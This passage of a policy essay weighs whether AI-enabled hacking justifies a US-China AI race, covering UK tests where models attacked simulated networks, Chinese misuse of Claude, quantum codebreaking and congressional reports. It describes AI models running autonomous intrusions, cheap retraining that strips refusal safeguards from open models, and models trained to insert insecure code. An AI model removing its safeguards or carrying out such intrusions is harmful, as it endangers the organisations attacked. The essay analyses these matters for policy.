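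The advantage he described is being able to see what the rival is doing. That is a defensive reason for wanting to stay ahead, because it requires no American attack. The case gives it some support, since Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, shut down the accounts and warned the victims.

This argument has several problems. The hackers had already broken into some of their targets before Anthropic acted, so the American lead had at first helped China. Graham called that lead "a direct result" of policies that kept chips from China, but he cited no source, and American companies' much higher spending could also explain it. He also wrote in the same statement that "many models available today could soon be able to conduct such an attack". If so, Chinese hackers could soon switch from Claude to a model that nobody monitors, regardless of the supply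 of chips. Brecheen likewise predicted that attackers would find other ways to get the technology.

Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that export controls hold back. That doesn't make Graham wrong, but it was worth asking him about. The first Democrat to question him, Shri Thanedar of Michigan, wanted to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, so he instead invited Graham to repeat the argument. Graham replied that Chinese laboratories with similar computing power could train models that hack as well as American ones, or better.

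Graham also wrote that leading in AI in 2026 and 2027 would "likely" bring significant gains in cyber, military and intelligence work. This was the closest he came to discussing AI-enabled cyber dominance, and his only evidence was the general trend in model capabilities. His prepared statement does not call for a government programme to build AGI.

### The intelligence agencies and the closed briefings

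The intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026, the day their leaders testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent in the assessment than in those of the two previous years. The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They also judged that armed forces had used AI in recent wars to help choose targets and speed up decisions.

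"Most capable competitor" is a judgement about ability. The 2025 assessment had gone further on intent, describing a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. Neither statement describes a plan to dominate foreign networks. Defense One also reported that the new assessment again emphasized the importance of American dominance in AI. If that paraphrase is fair, the emphasis comes close to a policy preference, which intelligence analysts are supposed to keep out of their work.

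Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the senators about a cybercrime in August 2025 in which someone used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One described the operation as "China-run", but the list of victims matches a criminal scheme that Anthropic had made public that month without linking it to China. The reporter may have confused it with the spying campaign. The difference matters to the argument for a race because a criminal using a commercial AI tool is evidence that the capability is spreading, rather than evidence of a rival state's programme.

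The evidence about capability improved again in April 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a skilled person. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The network was small and poorly protected, the model started with access to it, and nobody was defending it. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes the researchers as saying they "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

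CyberScoop reported that Graham and a colleague from Anthropic gave members of Congress a closed briefing on Mythos, following another that Anthropic and OpenAI had given to the House Homeland Security Committee. One attendee of Graham's briefing said that members of both parties focused on preserving the American advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". Members also asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Ogles told CyberScoop that he planned a public hearing on the model.

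This is the clearest sign that a demonstration of hacking ability moved lawmakers towards a race, though it rests on one unnamed attendee's account. That race was a competition for chips, much like the one Graham had described in December, and much narrower than the U.S.-China commission's crash programme. The members' question about federal agencies was at least as important, because an American lead does little for civilian networks if the agency that protects them can't use the best American model.

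### Spies in the laboratories

Two hearings that summer concerned a different danger, that China would steal American AI. On 25 June the House Select Committee on China heard from David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Shedd described a Chinese campaign to steal secrets through hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, and credited it with much of China's economic and military rise (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

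John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, agreed with other critics that the theft needed a response but warned against treating students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," he said. Graham had told Thanedar in December that Anthropic drew many of its best people from around the world, so a crackdown that drove away foreign researchers could also shrink the US lead in AI that it was supposed to protect.

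In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) focused the warning on the laboratories. Graham had written in December that every leading American AI laboratory was a target for infiltration by states and others.

Since theft can shorten a lead, the former officials' warning supports spending on security at AI companies. It also complicates the case for a crash programme, because if the laboratories are as exposed as the witnesses said, building more powerful models faster could let China steal them sooner. A government programme could impose military secrecy, though that did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project.

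### The UK institute's hardest test

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported results far stronger than those for Mythos. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike the April network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted attack route. Its builders also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

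| OpenAI model | Full successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, said the staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". In the spring, researchers could fairly say that AI attacked only small, neglected systems, but that was out of date by December.

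The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) noted that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stressed two more limits: no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

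The lack of defenders in the test matters a great deal, because a real company's security team might notice an intruder at some point in 15 hours and cut it off. An attacker who has to stay hidden must work more slowly and give up some options, and the test did not measure how well the models would do that. The real campaign in 2025 offers a rough comparison, in which an older and weaker model failed against most of about 30 real organisations. Stronger models would presumably do better, but the results from the simulated network don't show by how much.

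The test is very good evidence for a premise of the argument for an AI race, that AI will greatly strengthen cyber operations. After December 2026, that premise is hard to dispute.

The evidence on a lasting lead is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded in every run that finished, so a lead of one generation can be the difference between a useless tool and a dependable one. AI also makes attacks faster, so even a lead of a few months may be long enough to use. A supporter of the race can reasonably give both points considerable weight.

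Models that anyone can download have been only months behind the best ones. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months on hacking in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. On the network from the Mythos test, open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. One of those open models, GLM-5.2, came from the Chinese company Zhipu. If a seven-month lag held, by the middle of 2027 anyone could download a model able to defeat Zero Energy. The institute cautioned that its earlier measurements did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps, so the gap may have widened. The Zero Energy results do not measure an American lead over China because the institute had tested only OpenAI's models on it.

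Defenders can use the same models during those months. A company that spent $168 to have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its network could find and close the way in before an enemy had a comparable tool. Whether a lead favours attack or defence depends partly on who takes this step, which the test did not measure.

The test does not bear on the other three premises. A simulated company is nothing like a nuclear force, so the test offers no evidence that anyone could turn hacking skill into a disarming first strike. The lack of defenders in the test matters even more for a first strike, because a single alarm could warn a rival's whole military. The test also offers no evidence about Chinese intentions. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of those, though it documented espionage. No result from a test network can establish that a crash programme is the best response. The National Cyber Security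 Centre concluded that organisations should reassess their resilience now.

### The Council on Foreign Relations and the "cyber gap"

In September 2026, three months before the Zero Energy results, Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reached a similar view about the United States in *The Cyber Gap*. They argued that China had spent a decade getting into American water systems, energy grids, telephone networks and transport. They thought China wanted not only secrets but also lasting hidden access, which it could use to put pressure on Washington in peacetime and cause havoc in a war.

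This claim about Chinese intent is more specific than those of the commissions and most of the witnesses, and investigators can look for the behaviour it describes inside American networks. It has little to do with AI. China gained most of this access through ordinary hacking of poorly secured equipment and software, and the authors blamed the poor security on underinvestment and unsteady government policy. They wrote that American attempts at deterrence had not changed China's behaviour, and that American cyber operations had disrupted individual campaigns but done no lasting damage to China's capacity.

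They put the American lead in AI at "only" months, yet described a widening imbalance in cyber security in China's favour, because China can threaten systems that Americans depend on while Washington lacks both adequate defences and a credible threat in return. A supporter of the race could reply that the lead hasn't had time to show its value, since the models able to attack a hardened network are very new. That may turn out to be true of offensive operations, but American water plants would still be as easy to break into as before.

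The authors did not treat AI as a side issue. They wrote that it could now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and could also harden the same software on a large scale. Their plan has four parts:

- a clearer view of Chinese campaigns, with compulsory information sharing by large technology companies and sensors on the systems that control infrastructure
- higher costs for China, through cyber operations against its hackers, sanctions and export controls
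- stronger networks, with liability for companies that sell insecure products, mandatory security standards in critical sectors and AI tools to fix software before an enemy attacks it
- more staff and expertise in the federal government

The plan includes attack as well as defence. It also includes more regulation than Graham or Hansen proposed, though most of it would fall on makers of ordinary software and operators of infrastructure. An American lead in AI would help defenders repair software, provided they get the tools first. The authors conceded that even complete success would not keep China out entirely. They hoped to make intrusions more expensive and to stop one breach from spreading to thousands of victims.

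They thought everything else depended on rebuilding federal capacity. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, had already complained in his written statement for the December 2025 hearing that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year. He called for closer oversight of the agency and a long-term renewal of the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire the following month.

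## The US-China commission's 2025 and 2026 reports

The U.S.-China commission (USCC), which in 2024 had called for a crash programme to acquire AGI, reported to Congress again in November 2025 and November 2026. In 2025 the commissioners made an explicit cyber argument for a race to build quantum computers, and mentioned AI only in brackets. By 2026 they were more concerned with data, chips and Chinese AI models that anyone can download.

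### Quantum First

In recommendation 11 of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), USCC asked Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, focused on making quantum computers outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The commission also proposed "significant funding", without naming a sum, along with fellowships, better laboratories and an institute to develop quantum software.

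The commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence) will control the encryption of the digital economy" and gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". They had made no such claim of lasting cyber superiority when they defended the AGI programme. The word "targeting" extends the claim beyond espionage, since an army that reads its enemy's messages can find ships and missile units. The advantage the commissioners described is still much less than the ability to carry out a disarming first strike.

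### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Two kinds of encryption protect an ordinary web connection. A fast cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), scrambles the data with a secret key that both computers hold. Public-key encryption lets the computers agree on that key over an open line and lets a website prove its identity. A large quantum computer would be a serious danger mainly to public-key encryption.

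In RSA, a widely used public-key system, the owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. A typical published number has 617 digits, and ordinary computers have no practical way to recover the primes from a number that long.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a quantum computer do it. The steps are easiest to follow with a tiny number such as 15:

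1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Multiply 7 by itself repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four.
3. Halve the length and raise 7 to that power, which gives 49. The numbers on either side of it are 48 and 50.
4. Find the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5. These are the primes.

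An ordinary computer can do all of this for a 617-digit number except find the length of the pattern, which is far too long to run through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It can therefore calculate the remainders for a vast number of powers in one pass. Reading the result immediately would give only one random remainder, so the machine first applies an operation that cancels out most of the possible answers and strengthens those related to the pattern's length. After a few runs, ordinary arithmetic gives the length and then the primes. If a starting number fails, the machine tries another.

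A version of Shor's algorithm also breaks the elliptic-curve cryptography that many web connections rely on. The best known quantum attack on AES is much less effective, and doubling the key length makes up for it.

The main obstacle is that qubits make errors, so a machine needs many of them to produce one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that factoring a 617-digit RSA number would take 20 million qubits. In May 2025, six months before the commission reported, Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. The largest quantum computers that year had roughly a thousand. The commissioners therefore had good reason to think the threat was getting closer, though the machines were still far from the size required.

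Even a machine of that size would not control the encryption of a whole economy. At about a week per key, it would break some 50 keys a year, and many web connections create a new key for every session, so an intelligence agency would have to choose its targets carefully. The agency might do more damage by forging signatures. If it worked out the private key that a company uses to sign software updates, it could send out malware that customers' computers would accept as genuine.

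### What AI adds

The commissioners didn't explain what AI would contribute. It might help engineers build a quantum computer sooner. For example, Google DeepMind has trained a neural network to identify errors in a quantum processor. AI might also find ways to run Shor's algorithm with fewer qubits. Once an agency had decrypted a rival's messages, AI could translate and search far more of them than human analysts could read.

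AI can also get around encryption without a quantum computer. A model that can break into a network can copy the keys or read messages before the sender's computer encrypts them. After the UK's 2026 tests, this looks like a nearer danger than quantum codebreaking for organisations with weak security. But the access lasts only until the victim finds the intruder and replaces the keys, so it also gives little support to the idea of permanent control.

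### Replacement encryption

Post-quantum cryptography is designed to protect against attacks by quantum computers, and it runs on ordinary phones and servers. It uses public-key systems built around mathematical problems for which nobody knows a quantum shortcut. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for such systems in August 2024, after a competition lasting almost eight years.

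The main weakness in the commissioners' claim is that a country leading in quantum computing could read the messages of anyone who had been slow to change encryption systems, but would have no control over those who had changed. Its advantage would probably be greatest at the start and shrink as others upgraded, much as a secret way into a network loses its value when defenders repair the flaw. This would also limit an American lead. China opened its own search for replacement systems in February 2025 and would presumably protect its most sensitive networks early. If the United States reached its goal in 2030, the messages it most wanted to read might already be out of reach.

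The commissioners still have a reasonable case for urgency. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, and upgrading the encryption doesn't protect messages already copied. The names of agents or the design of a weapon may still be valuable in 2035. Replacing encryption is also slow. A 2022 White House memorandum aimed to remove most of the quantum risk from federal systems by 2035, five years after the Quantum First deadline. A hostile government with a working quantum computer in 2030 could do a great deal of harm in those five years.

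The replacements could have weaknesses too. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, which was still under consideration in the American competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI could speed up the search for such weaknesses. To guard against them, engineers often combine an old system with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google's Chrome browser began doing this by default on desktop computers in 2024.

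These are all reasons to switch to post-quantum cryptography quickly. The commissioners did ask for money for it, but they presented it as one part of a race to lead and did not mention that it would reduce what the winner gains. If China secretly had a codebreaking quantum computer, finishing the switch by 2030 would protect Americans better than owning a similar machine, which would not stop China from reading American messages. An American machine would be useful for spying on others and for research on drugs and materials, and the research is a good reason to fund quantum computing whether or not anyone else is ahead.

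### A presumption about China

The commission was unusually direct about how little it claimed to know of China's intent. "For the purposes of this recommendation", it wrote, the commission "presumes that China is actively racing to develop cryptographically relevant quantum computing capabilities". It added that China was "likely concealing the location and status of its most advanced efforts".

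The commissioners labelled their assumption as one, as intelligence analysts have to, which is better practice than Jacob Helberg's flat statement in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. But the recommendation has no notes, and its only stated basis for the assumption is that China had "mobilized state-scale investment and industrial coordination" to dominate quantum systems and standards. That is evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show how close China is to breaking encryption.

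The presumption of secrecy also makes the claim very hard to disprove, because a lack of visible progress in China fits it as well as visible progress would. Mike Kuiken reasoned the same way about AGI in 2024, when he told fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. The commission later made his advice part of its formal case.

The commissioners may have had secret evidence. Recommendation 8 in the same chapter is a single sentence that refers readers to a classified annex on competition with China in advanced technology. The annex could contain intelligence about Chinese quantum computers, or even further advice on AGI.

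They also collected plenty of open evidence. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists six public hearings and 50 expert witnesses, down from 59 the year before. The commission also corrects factual mistakes, and its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) fixed errors in a chart about China's part in a disinformation campaign. Outsiders can't check a presumption in the same way, because it isn't presented as an established fact.

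### Renting chips

On AI, the public recommendations alongside Quantum First concentrated on chips and did not repeat the call for an AGI programme. The commissioners wanted advanced chips to include tracking technology to catch smuggling. They also wanted to move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, under which Chinese customers would no longer be able to buy chips above a certain level of performance but could use some of them through cloud services. The cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report anyone they suspected of using the chips for military or espionage purposes.

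The commissioners presented this as a way to manage competition in a fast-moving field and to enforce the law Congress had passed. They left the cyber benefit mostly implicit, which is that a company can cut off a hacker who rents its chips but not one who has bought them. A month later, Logan Graham made a similar argument about American models when he said that Anthropic had caught Chinese hackers because they were using Claude. Both arguments hold only while Chinese users have no good alternative to American technology.

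### Two Loops

In March 2026, *Two Loops*, a commission staff paper (Luong, 2026), described how Chinese companies could gain from AI while remaining a step behind the American frontier. This was a reason to doubt that the best chips and models would decide the competition. The paper did not require a vote by the commissioners, but its themes reappeared in the annual report that November.

One loop is digital. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little for their use, so developers around the world adopt and adapt them. The laboratories learn from these adaptations, and their next models attract more users. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In January 2026, according to Luong, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an independent index of ability at about a quarter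 of the price.

The other loop is physical. Cheap open models make it easier to use AI in factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data that nobody can collect from the internet. Companies use that data to improve the systems that run those factories. Beijing has encouraged this by classing data as a factor of production, like land and labour, and by letting companies record it as an asset in their accounts.

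Luong concluded that American export controls mainly affect the digital loop, since they restrict the chips that companies need to train frontier models. The controls have much less effect on data from Chinese factories. As open models need less computing power to run, the physical loop depends less on advanced chips.

Luong repeated the commission's 2024 definition of AGI, which contains two standards, and compared it with a Chinese term often translated as AGI. In Chinese documents, the term means AI with broad abilities. Such systems might match people in some or all fields, but the term doesn't imply that they equal human intelligence. Chinese policy tends to connect the term with goals like raising productivity in manufacturing.

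Where a translated plan appears to show Beijing promising AGI, Beijing may be promising only adaptable AI for industry. The Chinese term is broad enough to include AGI, so the translation problem doesn't prove that China has no interest in it. But the problem is consistent with what Chan told a House committee the following month, that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

Luong's paper left it as "an open question" whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it only because it lacks chips. The answer matters for policy. If China is making the best of a shortage, it might join a race for the most powerful models as soon as it had enough chips. If it prefers to spread AI through industry, an American crash programme would be competing for something that Beijing values less.

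The paper's evidence is much easier to follow than the evidence for the 2024 call. For example, Luong cited an estimate that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. In a footnote, Luong gave a competing estimate of $98 billion for China. Luong also compared the computing power used to train the two countries' largest models. By those figures, xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

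The prediction that simply making models bigger would bring diminishing returns looks weaker now. In 2026, OpenAI's models went from failing the UK's hardest hacking test to passing it within one generation. The jump may have come from larger models, new methods or both, but frontier companies were still making fast progress on hacking.

Luong's key findings do not mention hacking or codebreaking, but the digital loop is directly relevant to whether a cyber lead would last, because a company that publishes a model also gives away whatever hacking ability the model has. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) noted that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. He cited a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

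### A visit to China and a report on data

In July 2026, commissioners made their first trip to China in seven years, visiting Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. They discussed AI and other subjects with Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses, according to *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026). Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, said they would try to return every year to keep their analysis up to date.

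The commissioners gathered some first-hand evidence on the visit, but less than they had wanted. Kuiken complained that they could not arrange many of the meetings they had asked for, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) from 观察者网 (Guancha), a Chinese outlet hostile to the commission. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said that Beijing regarded the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator. From China's point of view, letting technology executives speak openly to the commissioners carried risks and offered little in return.

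In August the commission published a report on China's data strategy, which was probably the basis for a chapter in November. According to Guancha's summary of a Reuters article, the commission argued that the main American AI companies had almost used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from companies, machines and the physical world that web crawlers could not reach. The commission thought this might put China ahead in software for commercial and military robots and improve its intelligence gathering.

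Kuiken, the commissioner who said he had proposed the AGI programme two years earlier, told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation.

The argument about data is plausible for robots, which have to learn how objects behave, but it applies less to hacking. A computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test network has worked, so a model can practise without records from Chinese factories. Stolen personal data would help spies in other ways, such as by showing which official is in debt or whom a target would trust in an email.

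### The 2026 annual report

The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. Chapter 7, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", is about data. Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers what the commissioners called China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights", or from the chip to the finished model. They labelled Chapter 8 "Part One", so they presumably intend to continue it.

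The commission made 30 recommendations, two more than in 2025, and marked ten as the most important. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, gives the main ones. The broadcaster had some reason to be friendly, since the commission had asked Congress in 2025 to restore its full funding, but its summary is mostly a plain list. The advice on AI and data includes:

- a "US data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data, with a system for people to consent actively to the use of their personal data
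- a rule that data brokers need a person's consent to sell or share personal information, and a ban on passing sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent
- independent security tests and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security work and other sensitive uses, with clearer disclosure of where a model came from
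- proof from exporters that selling advanced AI chips to China would not take manufacturing capacity that American companies need

The commissioners' cyber concern about AI, at least in this advice, is that Chinese models could expose American users to data theft or security flaws. An open-weight model that runs on a company's own computers does not need to send anything to China. But its developer could have trained it to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and testers might easily miss this. Special checks for a power company are therefore sensible, but they would not stop criminals or foreign spies from downloading the same model and using it to attack the company.

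The worry about data supports the rule for brokers, because the rule would close a legal way for China to buy data it might otherwise have to steal. The rule would not help against theft, which better security has to address.

The 2025 rental system would let American companies see what Chinese customers were doing, whereas the 2026 condition on chip exports is meant to protect American access to advanced chips, memory and packaging. An exporter could presumably meet the condition when there was enough capacity for everyone.

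The commission also found that the Chinese military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, quoted the commissioners as saying that China was trying to evade export controls to obtain the chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive". "Intelligentization" is the Chinese military's term for bringing AI into weapons, command and logistics. Chinese companies had also used Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

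A year earlier, the commissioners had wanted to permit remote use of chips, but only under a licence and with checks on customers. Without those checks, a Chinese company that rents chips abroad gets much of what it would get from owning them.

The detail closest to the cyber argument comes from 吳 (2026), *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The article reported that procurement records showed units linked to the Chinese military had sought advanced Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. It did not make clear whether the commission had supplied these records. Even if the records are accurate, "cybersecurity" could equally mean protecting the military's own networks or attacking others, and it is not evidence of a plan to dominate foreign networks through AI.

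The commissioners also judged that China still lagged well behind in computing power, "largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". Luong's figures suggest that higher American spending was another cause, although the two overlap, because Chinese companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy. A large American lead in computing power makes the 2024 call look less urgent. A supporter could answer that the lead is worth protecting because it is working, which is a good argument for enforcing the controls but doesn't require the government to build AGI.

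### From AGI to data

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main technology goal | Acquire AGI | Lead in quantum computing by 2030 | Manage data as a national asset |
| Cyber reason for it | None given when commissioners defended it in interviews | Control of encryption and a lasting intelligence advantage | Mainly China's use of data for intelligence |
| China's intent | Helberg said it was racing to AGI | An openly stated presumption about quantum computing | Evidence that its military wants advanced chips |

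Radio Free Asia's summary mentioned neither AGI nor a new Manhattan Project. It did not list all 30 recommendations, but it is unlikely to have left out a renewed call for such a programme. Quantum First replaced the AGI programme as the commission's main technological goal in 2025, and the data strategy seems to have replaced Quantum First in 2026. The commissioners may still have believed in AGI but decided that the government had less to do, since private companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

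The published evidence improved, mostly because the claims became easier to check. Investigators can trace a chip order or a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, and *Two Loops* lets a reader compare competing estimates. But this evidence concerns what China is trying to buy and how its companies use AI, so it doesn't fill the gap in the 2024 case. The best evidence of a Chinese race to AGI would be budgets, orders to laboratories or the testimony of people involved. The commissioners' cool reception in July suggests that such evidence will be hard to get by asking.

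## The November 2026 House report on Chinese AI models

Two days after the U.S.-China commission published its 2026 report, two House committees published a narrower report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The committees had documents and briefings from three of those companies, so they knew more about the market than the commissioners had learned in China. They also claimed that people from a Chinese military cyber unit had been visiting a leading AI developer, a more specific claim than any in the earlier documents.

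*Beijing's AI Playbook* was a Republican rather than bipartisan report, issued by Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China. They had opened the investigation on 29 April 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as examples of the Chinese developers that worried them. The list did not include Zhipu, which later got its own annex in the report.

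The chairmen wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the food-delivery company DoorDash at the end of July, according to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* (2026). All three supplied documents and briefed staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics. The chairmen mention no tests of their own in describing their methods. They relied on the companies' internal evaluations and other people's research to learn how the models behave.

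### What the companies use

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 model families that each cost it $5,000 or more to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

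Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Anysphere's customers had no easy way to find out that the American product they were using contained a Chinese model.

The chairmen compared this with Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers kept buying the two companies' cheap equipment after the House Intelligence Committee warned against it in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company thought it might need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen made a stronger point when they wrote that models are harder to trace than hardware, because anyone can download one, adapt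 it, rename it and pass it on.

### The first four findings

The chairmen made five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
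4. Beijing deliberately spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to make money from this.
5. The risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and the models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

For the first two, the chairmen cited a figure of 41 per cent for Chinese models' share of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models. They also cited a ranking that placed the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of customers from a single copy.

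The third finding concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including Zhipu, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the distillation.

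The chairmen wrote that while America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence,'" Beijing was using "stolen intelligence to close the gap". In 2024, by contrast, Jacob Helberg had described China as the country racing towards AGI. If the chairmen are right, an American crash programme would give Chinese developers better models to copy, unless American companies first found a way to stop the copying.

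The chairmen had better evidence of Chinese intent for the fourth finding than the earlier documents had for China's supposed race to AGI. China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Academics don't set policy, but the two sources together make it quite believable that China is deliberately trying to win foreign users. The aim they describe is commercial and political influence, not cyber dominance.

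### Hacking ability and hidden behaviour

The chairmen's main example for the fifth finding was Zhipu's newest open-weight model. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms can export to it. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The chairmen attributed this comparison to the developer, which competes with Zhipu. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. NIST's judgement deserves more weight because it has no model to sell, but it was comparing the model with other open ones.

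The House report concluded from this that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind the American frontier" in cybersecurity. Its own dates hardly support that. They put the decision to withhold Mythos from general release five months before the report on Zhipu's model. That gap is close to six months, and it is within the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated in July for open models in general. OpenAI's models had beaten a much harder test network by December, so a model that matched Mythos was still behind the frontier.

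The word "safely" is the more questionable part of the old assumption, because five months may be too short for a hospital or water company to fix its systems before anyone can download a tool that attacks them.

The safeguards on such a model offer little protection. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has its parameters can retrain it to comply. The chairmen cited an estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Such retraining helps criminals and small states most, because China's military could ask a Chinese developer for a version without safeguards.

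The chairmen's example of actual harm was a series of breaches at South Korean banks and financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool's origin doesn't show who used it. But the breaches are good evidence that the capability has spread, and they support what the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) had earlier concluded, that Chinese systems could already "contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations".

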